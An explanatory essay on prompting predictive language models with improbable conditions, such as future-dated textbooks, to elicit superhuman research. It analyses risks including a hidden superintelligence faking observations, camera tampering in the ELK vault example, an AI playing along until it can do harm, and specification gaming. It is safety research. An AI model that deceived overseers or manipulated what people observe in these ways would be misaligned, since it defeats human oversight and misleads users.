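# Prompting predictive models with unlikely observations to get superhuman work

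## Predictive models and what it means to condition one

A predictive model is trained only to estimate what text or other data is likely to come next. The language models behind today's chatbots start out this way. Around 2022, several AI safety researchers began to ask whether people could get useful work from such a model without ever giving it a goal. A person would give it the opening of a document that could exist only in an unusual world, such as a textbook written after two thousand years of research on one problem, and the model would predict the rest. If the prediction were good enough, the reader would have something close to the textbook. But novels, hoaxes and jokes can also open like a textbook, and a good predictor has to allow for them.

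### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, the model learns to predict each token (a word or a fragment of a word) in a huge collection of documents from the tokens before it. A large model's vocabulary typically holds between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), and the model gives each of them a probability at every step. Training then penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average penalty over many documents is smallest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

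A program generates text by drawing one token according to the model's predicted probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. If a person supplies the opening, the output is a sample of what tends to follow such an opening. This is conditioning, which means fixing some observations, usually with a prompt, and sampling what the model predicts alongside them.

A model at this stage is a base model. Developers train today's assistants well beyond this stage. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this later training as drawing out and refining one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. Gains in ability increasingly come from this later training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on that year's International AI Safety Report. The argument that follows is easiest to see in a base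 model.

### Why the author matters

How a text goes on depends on who is writing it. Web pages about Tim Cook, the longtime Apple chief executive, include biographies and also jokes about a man named Cook who no longer cooks. A model that has seen only the first few words does best to spread its bets over the possible sources (a source is whoever or whatever produced the text) and to shift them as more words arrive. In symbols:

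P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(source | text so far) × P(next token | text so far, source)

where the sum runs over all possible sources. Nothing obliges a network to carry out this sum explicitly. But its predictions have to come out roughly as if it had, or it pays in penalty.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small neural network on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes both sets, including their contradictions. A randomly chosen author writes each article by listing propositions they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without any mark of authorship, and trained the network to predict them. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, yet 31% of the articles the network then wrote fitted an A-believer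 and 33% fitted a B-believer, while the other 36% needed an author who believed both. A simple linear classifier identified the author type of unseen articles with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. This is close to the best possible score, which is about 97.9% if A and B are equally large and do not overlap, and each proposition is one token. Even an ideal reader would misclassify a believer in both whose first five propositions all happened to come from one set.

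Andreas could also steer the network. When he set its starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. He recounts a similar result on real text from Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was favourable, and forcing that unit up or down made the generated reviews positive or negative.

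Larger models infer a text's source imperfectly. Andreas opens with a sample from a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the time, in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died and also ate it throughout childhood because she always made it. No single author with settled beliefs would write that. Theoretical results are mixed too. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network used in current language models, on artificial data from a process whose hidden states the networks never saw. The networks came to encode how probable each hidden state was. Shai and colleagues explain that two hidden states may imply the same next token but different tokens later on, so distinguishing them helps with later predictions. However, *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that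 a next-token predictor's last internal representation, which it uses to make its prediction, need not contain the full set of probabilities over hidden states. Pretraining rewards guesses about the source where they improve prediction, but doesn't guarantee that those guesses are complete.

A model's guess about the source can also change how good its answers are. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of training. They then tested the finished model on common-knowledge questions. It answered 54.7% correctly with no domain in the prompt, 60.9% when the prompt began with the domain of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. The model's knowledge was the same in all three cases. The effect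 was much smaller across ten tests in which the prompt already contained worked examples. Made-up domain names suited to each test added only half a point on average, and a tenth of a point for a model trained without domain labels.

### Cameras and hidden states

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) extends the guess from the author to the world around the author. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. The model's "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training data: people write text, some of it reaches the internet, and programs collect it, filter it and cut it into tokens. The model estimates hidden states, which are facts about the world that the data reflect without showing directly, and uses them to predict what the camera will record next.

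They think the model represents the world around a writer, rather than just imitating one writer at a time. What people write depends on their surroundings, recent events and what others have said, so a model that knew only the writer would predict badly. They expect the model to represent the writer's immediate circumstances in detail and distant events coarsely, because distant events improve the prediction less. The date of a document is another hidden state the model has to estimate. If something leaves no trace that could enter the training data, we can't condition the model on it or ask the model for it.

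This is a hypothesis about what happens inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues list alternatives, including that the model is a loose collection of rules of thumb or an agent that only pretends to predict, and claim only that the predictive picture plausibly describes current large models. In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves (2023) describe a similar idea, the "simulator hypothesis", that a model trained to predict text will simulate the processes that produced the text if training optimises the model strongly enough. Nobody has established how strong that optimisation must be.

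On this view, the model treats a prompt as something the camera recorded, estimates which states of the world most likely led to it, and predicts what comes next from those states. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of buried treasure. If we learn that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that it was already in the ground yesterday. The discovery is evidence that the treasure was there, even though it did not cause it to be there. Similarly, if we conditioned on a researcher starting a project and asked for a record from a year later, the model would have to predict what happened during that year.

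The details a model infers from a prompt depend on the information it already has, and the person writing the prompt may not foresee them. Suppose the prompt implies that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he moved to live near his family. A model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area would infer a different cause, perhaps a stranger one such as an earthquake.

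### Observations are not facts

The comparison with cameras comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines an AI system controlling the machinery of a vault that guards a diamond. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts the camera footage that each would lead to, and carries out the one whose footage people like best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others tamper with the camera or let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, and the footage looks just as good. The predictor must somehow register the theft to predict the later footage correctly, but it outputs only the footage. More cameras help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them against a system that can plan around them.

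Their preferred remedy is to train the model to report what it has inferred about events off camera. The obvious way is to train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. The model might then learn to answer truthfully, or it might learn to answer as a person watching the footage would. Both would give the same answers in training but different ones when the footage is misleading.

Hubinger and colleagues ask what people can safely do with a predictive model whose hidden estimates nobody can read. Users can give such a model only observation conditionals, which are conditions on what someone would see or write. For example, they can condition it on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there. Similarly, they can condition a language model on a document that looks like a correct proof, but not on the proof being correct. A label giving a document's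 web address or date is also only an observation, since somebody could have faked it.

Hubinger and colleagues tried this with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from late 2022. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), it wrote that no single solution exists. When the title also presented the document as a technical report from ARC, the research group behind the diamond example, the model wrote a report claiming to contain a full solution. The researchers concluded only that they had obtained a prediction of a document that claims to solve the problem, and could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt at solving it. The model had been trained further after pretraining, and the same change of title did not seem to work on the base model.

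### The proposal and two of its prompts

The motivation for this approach is a worry that developers who train a system to pursue a goal may end up with one that pursues something else and behaves well only while they are watching. A model that only predicts, if that description is accurate, has no goal in the world that could turn out to be the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues think prediction is such a simple objective that a network is more likely to learn it faithfully than any other they know of. The model may also have learned more than any one writer knows, but it normally shows little of this because most of the writers it predicts are ordinary. Given the start of a student's essay, it should continue as the student would, mistakes included. The proposal is to give the model an opening whose most likely continuation is excellent, such as the start of a record of what many gifted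 people would produce with years of uninterrupted work.

Hubinger and colleagues put the limit of this approach at roughly what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in about five years. Beyond that, predicting human work no longer helps. The model must also already have the ability, because a prompt can only bring it out. They also warn of potentially fatal dangers if the model predicts the work of another AI instead of a human.

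Adam Jermyn, the second author of that paper, had already written out prompts of this kind. In *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), he assumes a model that stays accurate whatever one conditions it on, and gives it a list of observations about the world and the beginning of a text. His first prompt has no observations, only a text that begins "I am Alice, the world's best alignment researcher", adds that she would like to help, and introduces an interview with her. Jermyn points out that if this Alice then does well on a set of research tasks, she could be the expert she claims to be, an overconfident person who got lucky, or a hostile AI playing along until it can do harm.

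Jermyn deals with the lucky amateur by adding evidence to the prompt. One version includes 132 theorems with Alice's proofs, which makes real mathematical skill far more likely, but those proofs only cover problems people have already solved. He then adds that Alice has solved 47 open problems. The prompt leaves out her solutions but says that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed them. This allows for an Alice better than any living expert, but it also brings back the difficulty with the diamond, because the prompt contains only reports that these solutions are right. An Alice who had seized power could have arranged such reports. Jermyn therefore suggests starting the interview by asking her for some of the proofs and checking them independently.

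The second prompt describes a history instead of an author. In this history, humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and begins to spend 2% of its income on the alignment problem. These policies last two thousand years. Around the year 4000, researchers produce a textbook with proofs that its methods are sound, and others check it over the next century, by machine and by reading. The text the model is to continue starts with the contents of the textbook. Jermyn grants that this world is improbable and says he does not know how to describe a probable one in any detail. As a safeguard, he would sample several textbooks from slightly different histories, compare them, and run their proofs through checkers built in our world.

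A reader replying to Jermyn doubted that a real model would simulate anything of the sort. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, and a language model might likewise produce text that merely reads like a textbook. Jermyn himself says that much depends on the model staying accurate under such extreme conditions. He also treats the observations as a separate list, whereas a base model normally receives everything in its prompt as text. A sentence about a ban on machine learning in 2000, which in this case came from a 2022 blog post, contradicts most of such a model's training data. It could come from a world where the ban happened or from someone who made it up. The probability the model gives each explanation depends on how probable that explanation was beforehand and how likely it was to produce the sentence.

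## How an unlikely prompt changes the model's best explanation

Bayes' rule combines these two quantities, the prior and the likelihood. Multiplying the two for every possible source, and dividing by the total, gives the probability of each source once the prompt is known:

P(source | prompt) = P(source) × P(prompt | source) / Σ P(s) × P(prompt | s)

The sum again runs over all possible sources s. Because we divide by it, only the relative sizes of the terms matter. Even if every source was very unlikely to produce the prompt, their probabilities given the prompt still add up to one, and the source with the largest product of prior and likelihood gets the largest share.

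### A researcher, an AI or a forger

Suppose the prompt is the title of a paper that claims to solve a famous open problem. To use invented numbers, say 1,011 of every million documents have a title like this. One is a real breakthrough by a human researcher, ten are papers by an AI that can do the work, and 1,000 are forgeries or parodies. A good predictor would then write a forgery or parody about 99% of the time, which would only look like a solution.

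The person writing the prompt can add evidence that is hard to fake. Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing that the document stayed online for several days, that it did not first appear on April 1, that other experts analysed it in detail, and that researchers cryptographically signed endorsements of it. Suppose a real human breakthrough always passes all these checks, the AI's paper passes nine times in ten, and a forgery passes once in a thousand.

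| Source | Prior, per million | Share after the title | Chance of passing the check | Left after the check, per million | Share after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| AI | 10 | 1% | 0.9 | 9 | 82% |
| Forger or parodist | 1,000 | 99% | 0.001 | 1 | 9% |

The check removes almost all the forgeries and makes the human author about ninety times as likely as before. But the AI is now the most likely author, because its prior was ten times the human's and it was almost as likely to pass the check. More checks of the same kind would help slowly: if they were all independent and the AI passed each with probability 0.9, the human would become the more likely author only after 22 checks. A test of quality does little to separate a brilliant person from a capable AI, because both are likely to pass it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat fiction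 and parody as a minor problem that more observations should solve, and the prediction of other AI systems as a major one.

### A hidden AI that can meet any condition

The AI in this example only writes a paper, but Lucassen and Hubinger (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, consider one that has secretly gained enough control over events to make almost any condition come true, perhaps to influence people who read the model's prediction. They divide the worlds the model might predict into natural worlds, where no hidden AI arranges what people observe, and manipulated worlds, where one does.

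Let n be the model's prior probability that the world is natural, and c the probability that the condition comes true in a natural world. The probability that the world is natural and meets the condition is then n × c. A manipulated world has prior probability 1 − n, and by assumption the hidden AI meets the condition with probability 1, so this case keeps its full weight. Bayes' rule gives

P(natural | condition) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

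The table shows the result for three values of n.

| c | n = 0.9 | n = 0.99 | n = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

In the last column, the model starts out 99.9% confident that no hidden AI exists. A condition with a natural chance of one in a hundred leaves it 91% confident. At one in a thousand, a manipulated world and an ordinary one are equally likely, and at one in ten thousand there is a 91% chance that the model is predicting a manipulated world. Making the condition ten times less likely makes the odds of manipulation ten times higher.

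The split is even when nc = 1 − n, so c is about 1 − n when n is close to 1. Hubinger and colleagues call this a floor. If people condition on something less probable than the model's prior that a malign superintelligence already exists, they should expect to get the predicted output of that superintelligence. The floor could be high, because uncertainty about what other AI labs are doing might be enough to make that prior substantial.

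The risk of a manipulated world is already one half at the floor, so a cautious person would have to stop well above it. To keep that risk below 1% with n = 0.999, c has to be at least 99 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.1. That person could ask only for things that had at least about a one in ten chance of happening anyway.

Adding conditions also can't reduce the risk from a hidden AI below its starting value, because an AI that meets every condition never loses probability when people add another. For example, conditioning on a disaster that destroys the world's chip factories makes it less likely that anyone builds a dangerous AI later, but it is no evidence against one that already exists and could have faked the reports. Lucassen and Hubinger treat the chance that a new AI arises during the predicted period as a separate risk, which grows with the length of the period.

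A prompt also becomes less likely when people feed the output of one run into the next to get more work. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a year's research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so a prompt that shows it appearing overnight describes a stranger world. Each step lowers the probability that the research has a natural explanation, but doesn't lower the probability that a hidden AI produced it.

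Separate runs avoid this if the problems don't depend on each other. Suppose n = 0.999 and people need two results, each with an independent natural chance of one in a hundred. Conditioning on both at once gives a natural world only 9% of the time. Conditioning on each in its own run gives a natural world 91% of the time, and both runs give one 83% of the time. But the risk still adds up over many runs. If each run has an independent chance r of landing in a manipulated world, people should expect to land in one after roughly 1/r runs. Hubinger and colleagues note an exception, since the model may already be sure whether such AIs are likely while the people using it are not. Then either all the runs tend to be safe or all tend to be dangerous, and extra runs add little risk.

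A natural world can still contain forgers, so the text can be bad even when P(natural | condition) is high. Suppose the ten AI-written papers in the first example came from hidden AIs. After the title alone, the model would be 99% confident of a natural world, but the paper would almost certainly be a fake. After the strict check, the probability of a natural world would drop to 18%, and half of that 18% would be the probability that the real researcher wrote the paper. A condition strict enough to exclude the forgers also raises the probability that a hidden AI wrote the text.

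### How much a condition can multiply a risk

The formula for n and c assumes one particular danger. A more general result covers any bad outcome, including one that nobody has thought of. Let B be the bad outcome and E the event people condition on, with probability p according to the model. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(B | E) = P(B and E) / P(E) ≤ P(B) / p

The inequality holds because "B and E" cannot be more probable than B alone. Conditioning on an event of probability p therefore multiplies the probability of any bad outcome by at most 1/p. The same bound applies to the expected harm to a reader from the model's text, as long as harm is never negative.

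The bound is exact when every bad case meets the condition, as with the hidden AI. In that case p = nc + 1 − n, because p includes the manipulated worlds. With n = 0.999 and c = 0.001, p is about 0.002, so the condition multiplies the prior risk of 0.001 by about 500, which gives about one half, as before.

We can reach the same conclusion by imagining someone who samples worlds from the model without the condition and discards them until one meets it. This takes 1/p draws on average, where p is the probability of the condition, and the accepted world has the same distribution that conditioning would give. In this example, about two in a thousand draws meet the condition, one natural and one manipulated. Each draw is another chance for the bad outcome to turn up. Prompting the model with the condition skips the discarded draws but doesn't reduce the risk.

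In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which rests on the same bound. She wanted an alternative to systems that always choose the action with the highest expected score, since the score may omit something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), announcing her work, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, which might do so even if it caused a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take weighted by how likely they are. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. The expected harm from choosing from the top 10% is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and for the top 1% it is at most a hundred times.

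Carey (2019) states in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Quantilizing is the same as conditioning if every text that meets the condition scores 1, every other text scores 0, and q equals p, the probability of meeting the condition under the base distribution. The top q fraction then consists of exactly the texts that meet the condition.

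The comparison also shows a limit on the guarantee about harm. Carey separates the score people write down from the effects they leave out, and assumes that ordinary human behaviour has an average hidden loss of at most k. If the hidden effects can only be harmful, a quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most k/q, and no other strategy that multiplies the probability of an action by up to 1/q has a better guarantee. But if hidden effects can also be very good, ordinary behaviour may have a small average loss only because large benefits offset large harms, and selection could keep the harms and discard the benefits. Carey proves that in this case only plain imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. The essay *When to use quantilization* argues that we should assume hidden effects can be good or bad when a task is general and autonomous, because its effects may spread far beyond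 what anyone scored. A quantilizer then still has a bound on the probability of a bad outcome, but not on the average net result.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, in which a car climbs a hill, a one-legged robot hops and a player keeps a pinball in play. Each task had a misleading score, and programs trained to maximise it did so in ways he didn't want. The pinball player, for instance, trapped the ball between two bumpers and left it bouncing there. Quantilizers did better than these programs on all three tasks, judged by what he really wanted. Compared with simple imitation of human play, the hopping robot clearly improved when it imitated the top 1% of demonstrations, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. That guarantee limits the damage but does not ensure an improvement.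 Carey also notes that his quantilizers only approximated the ideal one, because they learned from a limited sample of play.

MIRI's announcement adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason to worry about repetition is that the bounds multiply. If someone selects the top tenth at each of five successive steps, each step multiplies the bound by 10, so the bound on the whole sequence is 100,000. For a language model, a single condition on a finished document multiplies the bound by 1/p only once. Someone who generates a paragraph at a time and keeps only the best at each stage may end up with a much weaker bound than the one for any single choice.

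### Selection without a goal

The model only applies Bayes' rule, or something close to it. This raises the probability of explanations that make the condition in the prompt more likely, and it doesn't require the model to have goals.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, makes this precise for a common training method. Developers let a system attempt a task many times, keep the attempts that succeeded, and train the system to imitate them. For a language model, each decision is the choice of the next token given the text so far. With exact imitation, the new probability of a choice is its old probability conditional on eventual success:

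new probability of a choice = P(choice | situation, eventual success)

Russo proves that conditioning also gives the exact solution of an optimisation problem. Among all ways of choosing within a certain distance of the old one, the conditioned one improves success the most, to a first approximation. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when the new way of choosing relies on choices that were rare before. Nobody has to write down the optimisation problem or run an algorithm to solve it.

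The gain depends on how much the available choices differ. In Russo's example, a player chooses at random between a machine that pays out 49.5% of the time and one that pays out 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successful rounds raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. The gain is small because the payout rates are so close that a successful round is only slightly more likely to have come from the better machine.

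In the example, the three authors pass the check at very different rates. Only 11 of the 1,011 papers with the right title pass, or about 1.1%. If we draw an author from the distribution after the check and have that author write another paper, it passes 83% of the time. Most of this 76-fold improvement comes from the AI. By Russo's theorem, exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, but success here means passing the check, and the theorem doesn't cover who wrote the paper or why.

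Conditioning a model on an unlikely success also selects for luck. Russo warns that successful attempts reflect both good actions and lucky draws from the environment, and that a system can copy the actions but not the luck. Suppose someone conditions a model on a report that a new drug cured all ten patients in a trial. This raises the probability that the drug works, but also the probability that the patients would have recovered without it. Someone who makes the drug described in the predicted report may therefore find that it cures fewer patients.

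The strength of the selection can be measured in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a measure proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, which counts how many times the set of possible outcomes must be halved to leave only those at least as good as the one achieved. The second best of eight outcomes is in the top quarter, which takes two halvings, or two bits. By the same count, a condition of probability p applies log2(1/p) bits of selection, so one in a thousand is about 10 bits and one in a million about 20. In *Measuring optimization power*, Yudkowsky observes that this quantity is also how surprising the outcome would be if no optimising process were at work. A strongly selected outcome is therefore evidence for an optimiser, and conditioning on such an outcome makes a hidden AI more believable.

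### How well the assumptions hold

The floor depends on a hidden AI that meets every condition with probability 1. If it manages this only with probability s, the odds become

odds of a manipulated world = (1 − n) × s / (n × c)

The probability s depends on both whether a hidden AI could arrange the observations and whether it would. If only one such AI in ten would do so (s = 0.1), then with n = 0.999 and c = 0.001 the probability of a natural world is 91% instead of 50%. Hubinger and colleagues also say that the floor drops in proportion to the AI's chance of success. If s is smaller than c, the condition is evidence against a hidden AI.

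A reader of Lucassen and Hubinger's post proposed making s small on purpose. People could draw up ten equally good conditions and choose one at random, leaving a hidden AI at best a one in ten chance of guessing which to arrange. Someone replied with an example of four events that cannot happen together, each with a natural probability of one in eight. If people pick one at random, a natural world meets the condition one time in eight and a hidden AI guesses it one time in four, so the odds of manipulation double. But people could instead ask for any one of the four to happen. That condition has a natural probability of one half and a hidden AI always meets it, so the odds also double. By this argument, choosing at random is no better than setting the weaker condition. The person who gave the example called this a hunch and wanted a proof before giving up on the idea.

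The calculation also uses the model's own probabilities, which may differ from those of the person writing the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that has learned enough about international politics that it assigns an extremely low probability to a major nuclear war. A person who thinks such a war fairly plausible might use it as a safe condition and end up below the floor without knowing it. People may be able to get the model's probabilities for future events beforehand, but Hubinger and colleagues think this would be much harder for an alternative version of the present. Lucassen and Hubinger list as an open question whether anyone can safely measure the model's prior for a hidden AI.

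Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study an ideal predictor that learns from the actions of trusted people. In a new situation, even this predictor has to give some probability to acts those people would never commit, because it doesn't have enough information to rule them out. Suppose they would never sabotage a proof, but the model puts the chance at one in ten thousand. Conditioning on an event of probability one in a thousand could raise this to 10%. The 1/p bound still limits the increase relative to the model's original probability, but there is no such bound relative to the trusted people, whose true probability was zero.

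Cohen and colleagues show why more data fixes this only slowly. For every hypothesis about how people behave, the model also has to consider a slightly more complicated one, in which people behave the same way until some unprecedented event and then do something quite different. Until that event happens, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so seeing more ordinary actions doesn't change their relative probability, which depends on how much longer the second takes to describe. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this process is extremely slow. A prompt from an unlikely world may be one of these unprecedented events.

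Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that learn to maximise a reward under a penalty for straying from a predictive model. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much likelier the new system makes its own outputs than the predictive model did. Conditioning on an event of probability p produces a KL divergence of exactly log(1/p), so the two cases are closely related. The researchers also tested the idea on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. They found that the base model tended not to rule out simple behaviour and that a system trained on top of it exploited this, with results they call bad though not catastrophic. Their proof concerns an ideal reasoner that prefers short descriptions, and real networks may share that preference only in part.

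The calculation may be too pessimistic if it underestimates c, which is easy to do by considering only how unlikely the condition looks in the world as we know it. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model shown extremely good research in the present might infer that the whole field is further along than in our world, which would make the result less strange. As an invented example, the result might have a one-in-a-million chance if the field is where it seems to be. There might also be a 1% chance that the field is far ahead of what the public has seen, in which case the result would have a 1% chance. This second possibility contributes one in ten thousand, so c is about a hundred times higher than the first estimate. A model with a detailed picture of how the world might differ will account for more possibilities like this.

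Spelling out such a route in the prompt doesn't help. Each added detail is one more thing that has to be true, so it can lower c but never raise it, and a hidden AI that can arrange anything will arrange the detail too. Lucassen and Hubinger advise using the broadest condition that still gets the wanted result. For example, a prompt that names three particular reviewers has a lower c than one that leaves the model to fill in the names.

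## Asking for text from the future

A later date can also raise c. A finished solution to a hard problem has almost no chance of appearing this week, but may have a fair chance of appearing by 2050. Someone who wants the solution could put a future date in the prompt, for example by having the model continue a page headed with the name of a research forum and a day in March 2050. If the model predicts how the field is likely to develop and what researchers will be publishing by then, the reader gets decades of research early. Hubinger and colleagues see this as a possible way to speed up alignment research.

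But a model given a page dated 2050 could also predict what somebody writing today would put under that date. People already write many such texts, including science fiction, satire and encyclopedia articles from the future that players write for games. The page would then contain only what a present-day writer could imagine, and no present-day writer has the results that researchers will reach by 2050.

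### Extrapolating and pretending

Every document in a model's training data was written before the developers stopped collecting data, even if it is headed "2050". A model that only reproduces the patterns in those data will therefore always write present-day text under a future date.

To do anything else, the model has to treat its training data as a sample from a larger process that continues after T, such as "whatever people put on the internet and developers collect". Hubinger and colleagues think this is plausible. The training data cover many dates, so the model may allow for later ones too. Developers also sometimes train a finished model further on newer text. The model must also be at least a little uncertain about when the collection stopped.

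We can put this in the same form as the earlier calculations. Let e be the probability the model gives to a page coming from a later collection that reaches 2050, g the share of pages in that later collection that genuinely have a heading like the one in the prompt, and f the share of pages in the present collection that have such a heading falsely. Then

odds that the page is from 2050 = (e × g) / ((1 − e) × f)

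With the invented values e = 1/10,000, g = 1/100 and f = 1/100,000, the odds are about one to ten, so the model would write as a present-day author about 91% of the time. If e is zero, because the model has learned that its data stop at a fixed date, it will always write as a present-day author.

Suppose the prompt contains so much evidence of quality that fiction becomes unlikely, but the model still assumes that the page comes from the present. Such an excellent result appearing now would be so improbable that a hidden AI becomes a likely explanation. Hubinger and colleagues therefore see two drawbacks in a model that predicts only the present. It may never show abilities that no one alive has, and forcing it to show them may be more dangerous than asking about the future. But the future may contain powerful AIs whose writing we would rather not read. Hubinger and colleagues say they are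 agnostic about which approach is better.

### What one world's text can teach

In online discussions of these prompts, one alignment researcher argued that the difficulty goes beyond dates, because every text in the training data comes from our world. A novel about a peaceful and prosperous 2050 shows what someone in our world imagined that future would be like, but the purpose of asking for a text from that future is to get ideas that nobody here has had yet.

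Someone replied that models already learn to write for many different contexts. Given "a forum post from 2050", a model might write science fiction with the genre's usual plots and clichés, or it might write a factual post that continues current trends. Enough prompting could make the factual post more likely.

The researcher accepted that a model could plausibly learn how forum posts change over time and carry the change forward, because the posts in the training data span many years. He did not accept that this would work for a post by someone who has spent thirty years in a stable, research-friendly world where AI never takes over. If our world is not heading that way, no training text comes from such a world, and the data contain no variation from which a model could learn how people there write. He allowed one exception, a prompt containing a program that simulates researchers in a safe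 environment, but anyone who could write that program would not need the language model.

I think this shows that a date is easier to extrapolate than a different history, but "no variation" may be too strong. The training data include text from countries and periods with very different laws, levels of wealth and attitudes to research. A model that estimates these features separately might combine them in ways it has never seen, much as it can write a letter from an invented town. But it might not be able to predict the ideas people would have under those conditions, and Jermyn's two thousand years without machine learning would require recombining features on a very large scale.

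Predicting a post from 2050 takes much more extrapolation than predicting one from next year, provided its author keeps developing new ideas. But a model that extrapolates very well may predict that an AI will be writing the posts by 2050. The model therefore has to generalise far enough to be useful but not so far that it predicts such an AI, and nobody knows how wide that range is. The researcher advised asking only for text from the near future and reading the output carefully before going further.

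He also considered changing the model's internal state directly, so that it predicts a world without an AI takeover. Suppose the model gives only a one in a million chance of no takeover by 2050. The most likely ways to avoid one may then be nuclear war or an asteroid, and those worlds would produce hardly any research. We would have to specify much more than "no takeover" to get a world where people carry on working.

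### Early tests with future dates

The first tests used models that are now several generations old. In an earlier version of their paper, Hubinger and colleagues added a future date, instead of the ARC label, to the title about a full solution to the alignment problem. They removed that example after further experiments convinced them that the date did not clearly have an effect. The remaining example changes the apparent author but not the date. It is weak evidence because it has only one output for each title, although they say they took the first output each time and did not pick the best.

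They also gave excerpts from newspaper articles to text-davinci-002, a slightly earlier OpenAI model, and asked it whether they were authentic. The model often judged articles dated before 2022 authentic and later ones inauthentic, even if the text contained no obvious clue to its period. But it did not reject articles steadily more often as the dates got later. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100.

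The model also missed simple inconsistencies between an article's date and its content. It accepted an article about Democrats doing well in the midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when there are no midterms, and an article about snow in New York dated to July. The date affected its answers, but it does not seem to have checked whether the events fitted the date. A model that makes these mistakes is unlikely to work out what researchers will have discovered by 2050.

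When Hubinger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for text from the future, it tended to use "today" for the actual present, even when explicitly told not to. They concluded, with little confidence, that the model treated text about the future as fiction. Their best guess was that models of the time mostly simulated an altered present. A model's answer about whether an article is authentic may also differ from how it would continue that article. OpenAI had also trained both models further after pretraining.

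### Date and address tags

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could tag every training document with its date and web address. An author can write any date in the text, but the developers would fill in the tag from their own records. A novel set in 2050 would be tagged with its publication year, so the model would never see a 2050 tag on present-day fiction. To get text from 2050, a person would put that date in the tag.

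In the formula, this lowers f. If the model expects only one page in ten million to have a wrong tag of this kind, and the other numbers are unchanged, the odds become about ten to one in favour of a page from 2050. A serious publisher's address also makes parody less likely. Without one, "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' post as well as a serious prompt. Supporters of the idea point out that if a tag names the journal *Nature* and the year 2040, the model only has to expect that *Nature* will still be a serious journal, and it should then make a real attempt at good science.

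The tags could also show how the model interprets a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues would insert them at random points in the training documents, with the date and address in random order. A person could then stop anywhere in a text, add the marker that opens a tag, and see which date the model predicts. If it predicts 2026 for a page that is supposed to be from 2050, the model is treating the page as present-day text.

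The model may still assign some probability to the tag being false, because the tag is only an observation. Hubinger and colleagues recommend that developers commit, as visibly as possible, to using only genuine tags in training. People could then put false tags in their prompts if the model has learned to predict only its training data. This could fail if the model has learned to predict any text that looks similar, because that text includes the prompts with false tags.

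A future date is also a value that the model has never seen, like the invented web domains that barely raised accuracy in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Unlike domains, years come in an order that the model could continue, but nobody can check in advance that it does so over 24 years. If e is zero, the tag makes no difference.

### Training in time order

Developers normally shuffle their training documents, so a model may read about an election before it has to predict an article written during the campaign. Hubinger and colleagues propose training in time order instead, so that the model always predicts text written later than what it has already seen. Asking for next month's articles would then be the same task it had done throughout training. A related suggestion is to train the model to predict tomorrow's newspaper from today's, with the time between them stated.

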